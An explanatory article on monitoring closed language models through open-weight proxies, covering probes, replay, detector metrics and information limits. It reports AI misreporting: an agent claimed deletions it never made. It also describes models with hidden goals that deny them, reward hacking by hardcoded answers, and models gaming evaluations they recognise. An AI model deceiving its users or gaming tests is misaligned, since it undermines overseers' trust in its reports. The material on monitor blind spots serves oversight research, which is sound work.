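# Using an Open-Weight Model's Internals to Monitor a Closed Model

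## Closed models, open models and what a probe reads

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are two such open-weight families. The strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, meaning that the companies keep the weights private and sell access through an API, an interface that lets customers send text to the model and get text back.

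Researchers who want to know whether a model misleads its users, or behaves well only while someone is testing it, often study the computation inside the model as well as the text it produces. Outsiders can do this with a closed model only if the developer allows it. One proposed workaround is to run an open-weight model (the proxy), read its internals, and draw conclusions about the closed model (the target).

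### What an outsider gets from each

Current closed models usually write out a long stretch of reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, but customers can't read it. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide from the time of GPT-5.5, the company withholds the raw reasoning and offers a summary on request. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, customers see only the final output by default. They can switch on summaries, but the reasoning itself is available only in encrypted form. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that a different model writes the summary, so an outside auditor who reads Claude's visible "thinking" is reading another model's paraphrase. The newest Claude models omit even this summary unless the customer asks for it.

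Some interfaces also return log-probabilities. A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The log-probability is the logarithm of that probability, so 0.8 becomes about −0.22. Log-probabilities give information that the text lacks, since a "yes" with probability 0.99 looks the same as a "yes" with probability 0.55.

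Log-probabilities are becoming scarce. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove log-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run with reasoning off, so they return no log-probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability field as always empty. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash had stopped returning log-probabilities when Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. This directly limits research. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), which compared open models with closed ones, had to use GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their log-probabilities were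 unavailable.

With an open-weight model, a researcher can read everything the model computes, including its activations, the vectors of numbers it produces at each layer for each token. The researcher can also compute gradients, which measure how much a chosen output would change if an internal number changed slightly. They can overwrite an activation partway through the computation to see whether the answer changes, or train the model further. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the common terms black-box access, where an evaluator can only send queries and read outputs, and white-box access, where the evaluator has activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. Grey-box access lies between them and gives a partial view of the internals.

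### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, typically with thousands of components, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part (also called the MLP) works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their result to the vector they received, so the vector is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Chlenski and colleagues write its state after layer l as

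h(l) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(l) + m(l)],

where h(0) is the token's starting vector and a(k) and m(k) are what the attention and feed-forward parts of layer k contribute.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector, takes its dot product with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, and normalises these products to get the next-token probabilities. The difference between two log-probabilities therefore equals the final vector's position along a single direction. So even an API that returns log-probabilities for several tokens reveals only a few coordinates of the last layer's vector, and it doesn't expose the vectors at earlier layers.

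A model's activations depend on its weights and the text it is given, regardless of who wrote the text. This makes it possible to run one model's transcript through another, a practice called replay.

### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from activations. The usual kind is linear, and CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, give a clear example of how to build one. They had Llama 2 13B write summaries, dialogue replies and restaurant descriptions from source material. Human annotators marked the stretches of each output that the source did not support. Every token inside a marked stretch got the label 1 and every other token the label 0. The researchers then recorded the activation vector h for each token at a fixed place in the model and fitted

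p = σ(w·h + b).

Here w is a list of learned weights, one for each component of h, and b is a learned number called the bias. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can be read as the probability that the token belongs to an unsupported stretch. The language model does not change. CH-Wang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the two parts of every layer because they could not know beforehand where the information would be easiest to read.

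Suppose activations had only two components, and take four labelled tokens: A at (2, 1) and B at (3, 2), both unsupported, and C at (0, 1) and D at (1, 3), both supported. Training starts with w = (0, 0) and b = 0, which gives every token p = 0.5. Each step then adds (y − p)h to the weights for every token, where y is the label, and y − p to the bias. The unsupported tokens contribute 0.5 × (2, 1) + 0.5 × (3, 2) = (2.5, 1.5). The supported ones contribute −0.5 × (0, 1) − 0.5 × (1, 3) = (−0.5, −2). The new weights are therefore (2, −0.5), and the bias stays at 0. Token D now scores 0.62, which is still on the wrong side, so training goes on, in practice with smaller steps. Say it ends at w = (2, −1) and b = −1:

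| Token | h | Label | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| B | (3, 2) | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| D | (1, 3) | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |

A new token at (1, 0) would get w·h + b = 1 and p = 0.73.

Geometrically, w is a direction, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it. Changes perpendicular to w don't affect the score. In the toy example, moving from (1, 1) to (2, 3) leaves the score unchanged.

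Training a probe finds a direction that separates the labelled examples, but that direction may not represent what the label names. If the unsupported sentences in a training set also happened to be the long ones, a probe for "unsupported" might be detecting length. CH-Wang and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when their probes worked well on the task they were trained for but poorly on the other tasks. This result comes from one model from 2023, but a probe that does well on its own test set still needs checking on other data.

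### Three behaviours that output can hide

In the everyday sense, deceiving someone means leading them to believe something you think is false. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents on tasks in simulated apps, uses a behavioural definition that is easier to check. It counts a model's report as deceptive if the report materially misleads the user about the task, the model's actions or the outcome. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up a Gmail account. It used up its query quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads.

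That report looks the same as a true one, but an auditor with the execution log can establish that the claim was false. The log doesn't show whether the model had registered that the threads were still there or had lost track of them. Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave intent out of their labels. Someone who wants to know about intent has reason to look inside the model.

Questioning the model may not help either. The Deception Team at FAR.AI (2026), in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and to deny having any such goal unless the questioner gave a password. Its denials were convincing. The example is artificial, and a reader with enough physics answers could spot the habit from the text. But the reader could not detect a goal that had not yet affected any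 answer.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested and not in real use. In an invented example, a tester gives a model control of a company mailbox, plants an opportunity to leak a confidential file, and observes that the model leaves the file alone. But the senders' addresses all end in "example.com", and the model may have noticed. A model that believed the mailbox was real and declined to leak would take the same actions and write the same closing message as one that behaved well because it recognised the test, yet the two could act very differently in a real company. Models sometimes write down their suspicion in their reasoning, but not always, and customers of a closed model see at most a summary of that reasoning. This matters because developers use such tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, and the FAR.AI team point out that relying on them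 means trusting that models cannot game them.

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting how success is measured, without doing the intended task. The FAR.AI team built a model that does this on simple programming problems. Given a problem and a single test case, it writes a program that hardcodes the answer to that case. For a factorial function tested only on 5, such a program would return 120 without computing it. The model then adds an argument that a general solution is unnecessary. This argument persuaded a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, to accept the program, even though the researchers had told it to look out for hardcoding.

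The evidence here is in the output, which is the program itself. But a user who is told only that the tests passed never sees that evidence, and a reader less capable than the program's writer can be persuaded to dismiss it. When the shortcut is less blatant, a program that fits only the tests could be a cheat or an honest mistake, the same ambiguity as in the Gmail report.

### Measuring a detector

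A probe returns a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. The true-positive rate is the share of cases with the target behavior that the probe flags at that threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of cases without the behavior that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen guilty case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

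The figure can look excellent when the detector is of little use. Take 100 deceptive and 1,000 honest transcripts, with these invented scores:

| Score | Deceptive | Honest | True-positive rate if alarms start at this band | False-positive rate if alarms start at this band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 20 | 10 | 20% | 1% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 70 | 40 | 90% | 5% |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 10 | 150 | 100% | 20% |
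| Below 0.4 | 0 | 800 | 100% | 100% |

Among the 100,000 possible pairs of one deceptive and one honest transcript, the deceptive one scores higher in the equivalent of 96,550, counting each tie within a score band as half. This gives an AUROC of 0.97. But an auditor who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of honest transcripts catches just 20 of the 100 deceptive ones. The ten highest-scoring honest transcripts barely affect the AUROC, because they are only 1% of the honest total, but they determine where a strict threshold has to go.

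Strict thresholds are hard to avoid when the behaviour is rare. If one transcript in a thousand were deceptive, then in every 100,000 transcripts the same detector at its 1% setting would correctly flag about 20 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 others.

Real monitors can also have a high AUROC yet miss many cases at a low false-alarm rate. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor for high-stakes requests that combined activations with visible features of the text. It had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught 64.2% of the high-stakes requests at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. A second monitor, meant to predict whether an agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 cases at the 5% setting. Gao treats the second result as inconclusive because it fell short of the minimum of 40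 positive cases set in advance.

Gao also calculates how false alarms accumulate when an agent gives a monitor many chances to raise one within a single task. If the false-positive rate is 5% per chance, the probability of at least one false alarm in ten independent chances is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To set a threshold and be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is no higher than α, an auditor needs at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − α) independent innocent cases, or 59 for a 5% rate and 299 for a 1% rate.

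### The models nobody outside can open

All of this requires access to h. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of how third parties could assess the leading AI companies, finds that outsiders often get only black-box API access, at the developer's discretion. It describes access to internals as highly limited at present and predicts that auditors will need it more as black-box methods reach their limits. Chlenski and colleagues start from the premise that the models most urgently in need of this kind of inspection are the least open to it. Academic groups study small open models and hope that the findings carry over.

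An outsider can write down the probe's formula for a closed target but has no h to put into it. A proxy supplies an h, but computes it with its own weights rather than the target's.

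## Three ways an open model can stand in for a closed one

Researchers use a proxy in three ways, and each supports a different kind of conclusion. One is replay, which means running a finished transcript through an open model and applying a probe to the open model's activations. An outsider could do this with the transcript of the Gmail agent that reported deleting threads it had never touched. Replay supports a conclusion about that one transcript, such as "this report is probably false".

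The outsider could instead do a parallel run, giving an open model the same mailbox and request and letting it do the job. The open model never processes the closed model's transcript. If the open model also misreports, and a certain pattern in its activations accompanies the misreporting, the outsider infers that the closed model, which behaved the same way, has a similar pattern.

The outsider could instead train a detector on the open model and give it to someone who can record the closed model's activations, which for this agent means Google. Google would then apply the detector, called a transferred probe, to Gemini's own activations as the agent worked through the mailbox.

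Chlenski and colleagues use the term "surrogate problem" for the general question of when measurements on open models justify claims about a closed one. The answer depends on the method, because replay, parallel runs and transferred probes rest on different assumptions.

### Replay, step by step

An early form of replay used probabilities instead of activations. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) described running ChatGPT's answers through Meta's LLaMA to estimate the token probabilities that ChatGPT did not return. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) give a full method for activations, which they use to find answers that go beyond the source passages supplied with the question. Zhang and colleagues apply a similar method to the transcripts of AI agents, with the open model GLM-4.7-Flash as the proxy.

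The auditor first rebuilds the transcript in the order the target saw and wrote it, including tool calls and their results. Order matters because whether a report misleads depends on what the target had seen when it made the report. Zhang and colleagues treat the output of code run in one turn as known to the target only from the next turn on.

Much of the text that a current closed model generates is hidden from the auditor. In a sample usage record in OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are hidden reasoning. Some providers offer a summary of the reasoning, which an auditor could give the proxy instead. But a different model writes Claude's summaries, and Anthropic says Claude never receives them, so the proxy would be processing words that the target neither wrote nor read. Asking Claude to write out its reasoning in the answer may not work either, since Anthropic warns that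 several of its models might refuse.

Some published tests of replay leave out this problem. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026), a method that filters a model's reasoning before checking its answer for errors, includes a "black-box" test in which the open model Qwen3-32B processes the target's prompt and full reasoning. The targets were two smaller open models that the researchers treated as closed, but nobody outside Anthropic could run the same test on Claude.

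The conversation also has to be formatted for the open model. A chat model takes in one long string of tokens, so software has to join the messages together, adding special markers that show who is speaking. The model's chat template sets the rules for this. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a documentation page from a company that hosts open models, compares two models built from the same base, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. Mistral puts instruction markers around each user message, while Zephyr puts a marker naming the speaker before every message. A model performs worse if the markers are wrong or duplicate ones the template has already added. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023), an earlier blog post, calls the wrong format a silent error because the program raises no warning. A probe run on a wrongly formatted replay would still return a score.

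The auditor also has to decide where to put the target's response in the proxy's input. It can go in the assistant's turn, as if the proxy had written it, or in a document for the proxy to review. Rathmayr and colleagues used a document with the source passages first, then the question, then the response after a label. They stress that the layout must be the same when the probe is used as when it was trained. The proxy's tokenizer often splits the text in different places from the target's tokenizer, so the token positions don't line up with those in the target's own computation.

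Long transcripts may not fit in the open model's input. Rathmayr and colleagues limited inputs to 4,096 tokens and cut any excess from the end of the response, though none of their test inputs exceeded the limit. Zhang and colleagues allowed each agent up to 60 turns and 8,092 output tokens per model call, so the output of a single call could be nearly twice that limit. Under the same rule, an agent's final report would be cut first.

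The proxy processes the text in one forward pass, a single run through its layers, and generates nothing. CH-Wang and colleagues call this forced decoding and point out that it can reproduce the activations a model had while writing, if the same model processes the same text. *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (2026) used the same procedure to pass answers from the closed GPT-4o-mini through Llama and Qwen models. This produces the open models' activations on the text, while GPT-4o-mini's own activations remain unknown.

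A mismatch in numeric precision, the number of bits that store each value, can also spoil this step. Rathmayr and colleagues trained and ran their probes at 16 bits. When the training and running precisions accidentally differed during development, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. An auditor who trains a probe at 16 bits and then compresses the proxy to 4 bits to fit it on cheaper hardware risks the same loss.

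The auditor then picks a layer and a set of token positions. Rathmayr and colleagues keep only the response tokens, because a faithful and an unfaithful answer to the same question share all the earlier tokens. In their tests on four proxies, the position just before the response gave an AUROC of about 0.52, close to guessing. The second-last token of the response gave 0.63 to 0.70, and an average over all response tokens gave 0.73 to 0.80. They read a layer near the middle of the model, because using the final layer lowered the AUROC by 0.054 to 0.078. They chose the layer using only training data. This avoids the common mistake of reporting whichever layer scores best on the test set, which makes the probe look better than it is.

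Pooling combines the tokens into one score for the transcript. Rathmayr and colleagues average the vectors, while Zhang and colleagues score each token and take the maximum. Suppose that a 400-token report contains one false sentence of 20 tokens, and that w·h + b is 3 for each token in that sentence and −2 for every other token. The average is

(20 × 3 + 380 × (−2)) / 400 = −1.75,

which is barely above the −2 of a fully honest report. The maximum is 3, so it catches the sentence easily. But if one honest token in a thousand reaches 3 by chance, an honest 400-token report has a probability of 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33%, of containing at least one. Averaging can therefore hide a short lie in a long report, and taking the maximum produces more false alarms as reports get longer.

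Finally, the auditor scores transcripts known to be innocent and sets the threshold so that few of them exceed it. These transcripts should come from the target and from the kind of task under audit. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe had an F1 of 0.763 on answers from six models, but about 0.40 on answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bad answers caught.) Only about one in ten of the GPT answers contained an unsupported claim, so false alarms made up a larger share of all alarms.

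Zhang and colleagues set their false-positive rates per turn but count detections per run, so false alarms accumulate over a run, as in Gao's calculation. At 2% per turn, about 28% of innocent runs of average length (16 turns) would raise at least one false alarm. For some properties, an outsider can't assemble an innocent set at all. An outsider can use an execution log to confirm that a model's report was true, but can't use any log to confirm that the model never suspected a test.

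### A parallel run on Claude and Llama

*When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) studies what models write when told to observe their own processing. The prompt asks for 1,000 numbered observations of what happens when the model processes the question "what are you?", and invites it to invent words for what it finds. Dadfar ran this kind of prompt 145 times on Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Thinking. All three produced words such as "shimmer", "pulse" and "loop".

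Dadfar could not access the activations of those models, so the study used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In 50 runs of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, "loop" and related words were more common when the size of the activation vector at one token predicted its size at the next well (a correlation of 0.44). When Llama wrote about roller coasters, knitting and other subjects besides itself, it used these words about nine times as often, but the correlation dropped to 0.05. Dadfar concludes that the words track something in the computation when the model is describing itself.

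Dadfar acknowledges that nobody can directly verify that Claude's "loop" also tracks something inside Claude. A researcher would need activations from the closed models to check that the mechanisms in Llama and Qwen also produce the behaviour of Claude and GPT.

Dadfar gives two reasons to expect the finding to generalise: the closed models converged on similar words, and both open models showed some link between words and activations. The convergence is weak evidence, since the models probably learned from much of the same web text. The open models also differ in the details. Qwen used "loop" too, but other words tracked its activations. "Mirror" and "expand" tracked slow oscillations in activation size, and "resonance" tracked peak size. Someone who had studied only Llama would have predicted the wrong words for Qwen, and would have no better basis for predicting Claude's.

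### A probe on the target's own activations

A transferred probe avoids this gap because it uses the target's own activations. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes on one open model, froze them, and applied them to another after converting both models' activations to shared coordinates. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC of a probe trained on the target itself. For example, if the target's own probe scored 0.90, a transferred probe that kept 85% would score 0.84.

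The closed model's developer, or an auditor to whom the developer has given white-box access, still has to run the target and record its activations, once for a set of shared reference texts and again for every case under audit. The outsider provides the detector, and the developer doesn't have to supply any labelled examples.

Bakker and Louizos also report that transfer can fail even when a probe trained on the target would easily detect the property. So the target's activations may still encode a property that a transferred probe doesn't detect.

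### What each inference assumes

Written out in full, the argument from an open model's activations to a conclusion about a closed model has four premises:

1. The probe tracks the property in the proxy, and not something that merely tends to accompany it.
2. The property is visible in the target's text, or both models have it.
3. The two models' processing is alike in the relevant respect.
4. The error rates measured in testing hold on the target's output.

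| Premise | Replay | Parallel run | Transferred probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe tracks the property in the proxy | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| The property is visible in the text or shared | Must be visible in the text | Must be shared | Must be shared |
| The models process the material alike | Needed only if the proxy's activations stand for the target's | Needed | Needed: the models must represent the property compatibly |
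| The error rates hold on the target | Needed | No detector runs on the target, so there are no rates to carry over | Needed, for the target's activations |

Whether replay needs the models to be alike depends on what the researcher wants to learn. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe is meant to detect claims that the source passages don't support. Such a claim would be just as unsupported if a person had written it, so the proxy and the target can work quite differently. *SelfCheckGPT* uses almost the same computation, but to estimate ChatGPT's confidence, so its proxy has to assign about the same probabilities as ChatGPT.

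The work on deception divides in a similar way. An auditor can use a replay to support the claim that a report is false without assuming anything about how the target works. To claim that the target knew the report was false, the auditor needs some trace of that knowledge in the transcript, because the transcript is all the proxy receives from the target. If the probe's direction was learned from the proxy's own lies, the auditor must also assume that a proxy processing someone else's lie resembles a target telling one.

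Of the three methods, a parallel run depends most on the two models being alike, which an outsider can do little to check. Chlenski and colleagues found that models that give the same answer often differ in which parts of the prompt led to it, so matching behaviour is not enough evidence. A parallel run can suggest what to look for in a closed model such as Claude or Gemini, but it yields no false-positive rate for that model.

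The assumptions behind a transferred probe are easier to test. Anyone who has the target's activations can run the probe on cases with known answers and check whether it ranks them correctly. In replay, an auditor can do the same with labelled transcripts from the target, as long as people can label the property from the transcript.

### Judges and behavioural tests

A text-reading judge uses the same transcript as replay, but the auditor asks a language model for a verdict on it instead of recording activations. Both methods therefore use the same information about the target, so any advantage of replay must come from a probe extracting more from the text than the judge does.

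Rathmayr and colleagues asked each of their four proxies to judge whether any part of the response lacked support, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. The probe on the same model did better in every case, by at least 0.166 AUROC, but it had been trained on 15,090 labelled answers, while the judge had a single untuned prompt. The probe's lead over a text classifier trained on the same annotations was at most 0.030.

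*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which looks for signs that an agent is about to leak a secret, controls for this difference in training. It compares the probe with a judge that reads the transcript and with a simple word-frequency classifier trained on the same labelled examples as the probe. If the probe beats the classifier, training alone doesn't explain its advantage. This is a fairly weak test, though, because the classifier ignores word order. A language model trained on the same labels to give verdicts would be a stronger baseline.

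Behavioural testing needs no proxy, because the tester prompts the closed model directly and records what it does. The main method in *SelfCheckGPT*, for example, samples several answers to the same question and measures whether they agree. However, a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. A parallel run can also include behavioural tests, such as Dadfar's 145 runs on Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. Those results would still be valid even if the findings about Llama's activations applied only to Llama.

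## What a transcript can reveal about the model that wrote it

In replay, the proxy receives nothing from the target except the transcript. Anything the auditor learns about the target from the proxy's activations must therefore come from the transcript or from information the auditor or the proxy already had.

### The information limit

Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures in bits how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. The outcome of a fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty, so a reliable report of it carries one bit. Conditional mutual information, I(A; B | C), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B for someone who already knows C.

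Let T be the transcript, h the proxy's activations, and z what the auditor wants to know about the target, such as whether it believed its own report.

1. The proxy's weights, the layout of its input and its numeric precision are all fixed, so the same transcript always produces the same activations: h = f(T).
2. Anyone who has T and the proxy can compute h. Seeing h therefore gives them no further information about the target: I(h; z | T) = 0.
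3. The information that T and h jointly carry about z can be added up in either order: I(T; z) + I(h; z | T) = I(h; z) + I(T; z | h).
4. The second term on the left is zero by step 2, so I(h; z) = I(T; z) − I(T; z | h). Mutual information is never negative, so I(h; z) ≤ I(T; z).

The last line is the data-processing inequality, which holds for any computation on any data, so a larger proxy or a better probe doesn't avoid this limit. Random noise in the proxy's arithmetic doesn't either, because the noise is independent of the target.

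The target's own activations can carry information about z that the visible transcript lacks, because they depend on the target's weights and hidden reasoning, neither of which the auditor has.

### Two writers, one transcript

Suppose two closed models are asked whether they favour any supplier, and both write "No, I have no such preference." One answer is sincere, but the other comes from a model whose developer trained it to favour a supplier and to deny it. The proxy processes the same tokens both times, so it computes the same activations and the probe returns the same score. Any threshold flags both answers or neither, and the AUROC is 0.5. More training data wouldn't help, since each pair would give the probe one vector with two opposite labels.

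FAR.AI has built a close approximation of this case. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional supplier and to deny having that goal. They compared its denials with the truthful denials of another trained model that did not have the goal. With the reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure. A probe on the models' own activations separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies while flagging 3% of the honest denials.

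The transcripts differed in wording and the activations came from two different models, so the probe might have partly detected which model was running. A second comparison used a single model, which has its hidden goal only when a line in its instructions marks the customer as a business. For business customers, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. For other customers, the model behaves like the original, and the probe flagged only 2% of the same kind of denial. An outsider who had the instructions could pass that line to a proxy, but nothing in it suggests lying, so only someone who knew how FAR.AI had trained the model could connect the two.

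Two real models will rarely write exactly the same things, but the limit also applies to near matches. Let δ be the largest gap between the probabilities that the sincere and the insincere model produce a transcript from any given set. Then every replay detector satisfies

true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + δ.

If δ is 0.05 and the auditor can accept false alarms on 1% of sincere transcripts, no detector that uses only the transcript can catch more than 6% of the insincere ones.

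An outsider needs more information from the target to get past this limit, but not necessarily its activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked "Did you respond truthfully?" after each denial and compared the log-probabilities the model gave to admitting and to denying. This comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913 across eight models with hidden goals, against 0.908 for their most flexible probe. An API that returned those log-probabilities would give outsiders much of the same signal, but most of the newest closed models don't return them.

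### How much of the writer's state gets into the text

The data-processing inequality limits the information a monitor can get about z from the transcript T to I(T; z), which may be high. One reply to the objection is that the text often already contains the information.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute trained models to assume that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked directly, one of these models said it had no information about the user's gender. But when asked to translate a first-person account of a trip to a bakery into French, it used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". The denial alone doesn't reveal the assumption, but an auditor with both transcripts can see that they conflict. Models built on Qwen 3.6 and trained to assume one gender or the other acted on that assumption in 78% of new situations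 where gender was relevant. That figure includes cases where the assumption appeared only in the reasoning, which customers of a closed model wouldn't see.

The limit depends on the text the auditor has, so collecting more transcripts can reveal more, while hiding the model's reasoning reveals less. When asked directly about the user's gender, the model wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny it. Any reader who saw that passage would recognize the lie.

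There is also some reason to expect a proxy to represent the state of a text's writer. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that language models sometimes form partial representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions when predicting the next word. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested a related idea by training small transformers on sequences from artificial sources that move between hidden states, a setting where the right answer could be calculated.

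One source they describe repeats a cycle of three steps: it emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, either 0 or 1. A reader who joins at an unknown point gives each step a probability of 1/3. The first digit the reader sees could be the fixed 1, with probability 1/3, or a 1 from the random step, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. If that digit is 1, the odds are therefore 2 to 1 that it is the fixed 1, and no reader can do better until the second digit arrives. If the second digit is also 1, the reader knows that the first was the fixed 1, because a 0 always follows the random digit.

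Shai and colleagues found that transformers represent probabilities of this kind. For a source with three hidden states, a linear map from the final activations recovered the ideal reader's probabilities for each state. When the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the inputs, it still worked on the other 80%, and the pattern vanished when they shuffled which probabilities belonged to which input. For another source, many different beliefs about the hidden state led to the same next-token prediction. Distances between activations, taken from all layers together, matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The transformer therefore kept more information about the source than it needed to predict the next token.

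This is about the best case for replay, because these transformers had trained on the same source they were tracking. Even so, they represent only a probability given the text. A perfect proxy that processed "No, I have no such preference" would represent how often writers of that sentence are insincere, but not which of the two models wrote it.

Text can also carry traces of its writer that ordinary readers wouldn't notice. In subliminal learning, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and have it write number sequences. A "student" model trained on those sequences sometimes comes to favour cats too, though nothing in them refers to cats. A transcript may therefore contain more information about the model that wrote it than a careful reader could find.

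However, the experiments give replay little direct support. The trait shows up after a student trains on many outputs, whereas replay passes one transcript through a proxy without changing its weights. The same paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute method of fine-tuning. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often picked up related traits along with the teacher's own, so the trace may not identify the exact trait.

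### Usable information

Another reply is that the ceiling holds, but real readers fall well short of it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory, the encrypted text carries as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. A reader with ordinary computing power can't use that information until someone decrypts the message.

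Their definition of usable information starts from a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use, such as all linear probes. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise, −log p(y), that any predictor in V can achieve when predicting Y from X. H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest it can achieve without X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

Computation can increase this quantity. Take an agent that was supposed to delete some email threads. Let a be 1 if the agent reports that it deleted them and 0 if it reports that it left them alone. Let b be 1 if the log contains a deletion and 0 if not. The report is false whenever a and b differ.

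| a (report) | b (log) | a × b | False report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

Together, a and b determine whether the report is false, so they carry one bit of information about it if the four cases are equally likely. But a linear probe that receives only a and b can do no better than answer 0.5 every time, so its usable information is zero. If a language model has already computed a × b, the probe can use that product too. The sum a + b − 2ab is 1 for every false report and 0 for every true one, so the probe can now separate them perfectly and its usable information rises to one bit. The model added no information, but it compared the claim with the log, which the probe could not do itself.

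This is a good defence of replay for anything the text determines. It also explains how Rathmayr and colleagues could get better results from a proxy's activations than from its written verdict. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) took a similar position on probes for grammar. It showed that, under a mild assumption, a model's vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does, and concluded that researchers need a formal account of how easy a property is to extract.

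For the target's hidden state, usable information helps only up to the ceiling. A logistic probe can always ignore its input and output a constant, and it can't beat the best possible predictor, so

I_V(h → z) ≤ I(h; z) ≤ I(T; z).

When the sincere and the insincere model write the same things, the right-hand side is zero and so is everything to its left.

An auditor who already has a judge's verdict may want to know what the activations add. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses conditional usable information, which is the information in one variable that a predictor can use beyond what another variable provides. The auditor could train one classifier on the verdict alone and another on the verdict plus the activations, then compare them on new cases. The activations may well help, because a verdict is a crude summary of a transcript, but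 the gain should shrink as judges improve.

### Properties of the text and states of the writer

Whether replay can work therefore depends on whether the auditor is looking for a property of the text or a state of the writer. A good enough reader could establish a property of the text, such as a contradiction between a report and a log, from the transcript alone. A state of the writer is a fact about the model that produced the text, such as a belief or an intention, and the text may not reveal it.

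Hollinsworth and colleagues make nearly the same distinction among lies. They define a knowing falsehood as a statement the model believes is false. They call it contextual if the preceding text contains clear evidence against the statement, such as a tool result, and introspective in most other cases. Under this definition, a knowing falsehood can be true if the model is mistaken about the facts.

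The contextual category relies on the assumption that a model believes clear evidence in its context. This is reasonable for a capable model and a short transcript, but less so for an agent that saw the relevant line fifty turns earlier and may have lost track of it.

| Case | What the text can settle | What remains a state of the writer |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | That it contradicts the evidence in the transcript | Whether the model knew |
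| Deliberate failure on a test | That the answers are wrong | Whether the model could have done better, and meant not to |
| Fabricated tool result | That the log contains no such result | Whether the model invented it knowingly |
| Omission | That the model had seen a relevant fact and left it out | Whether it withheld the fact or thought it unimportant |

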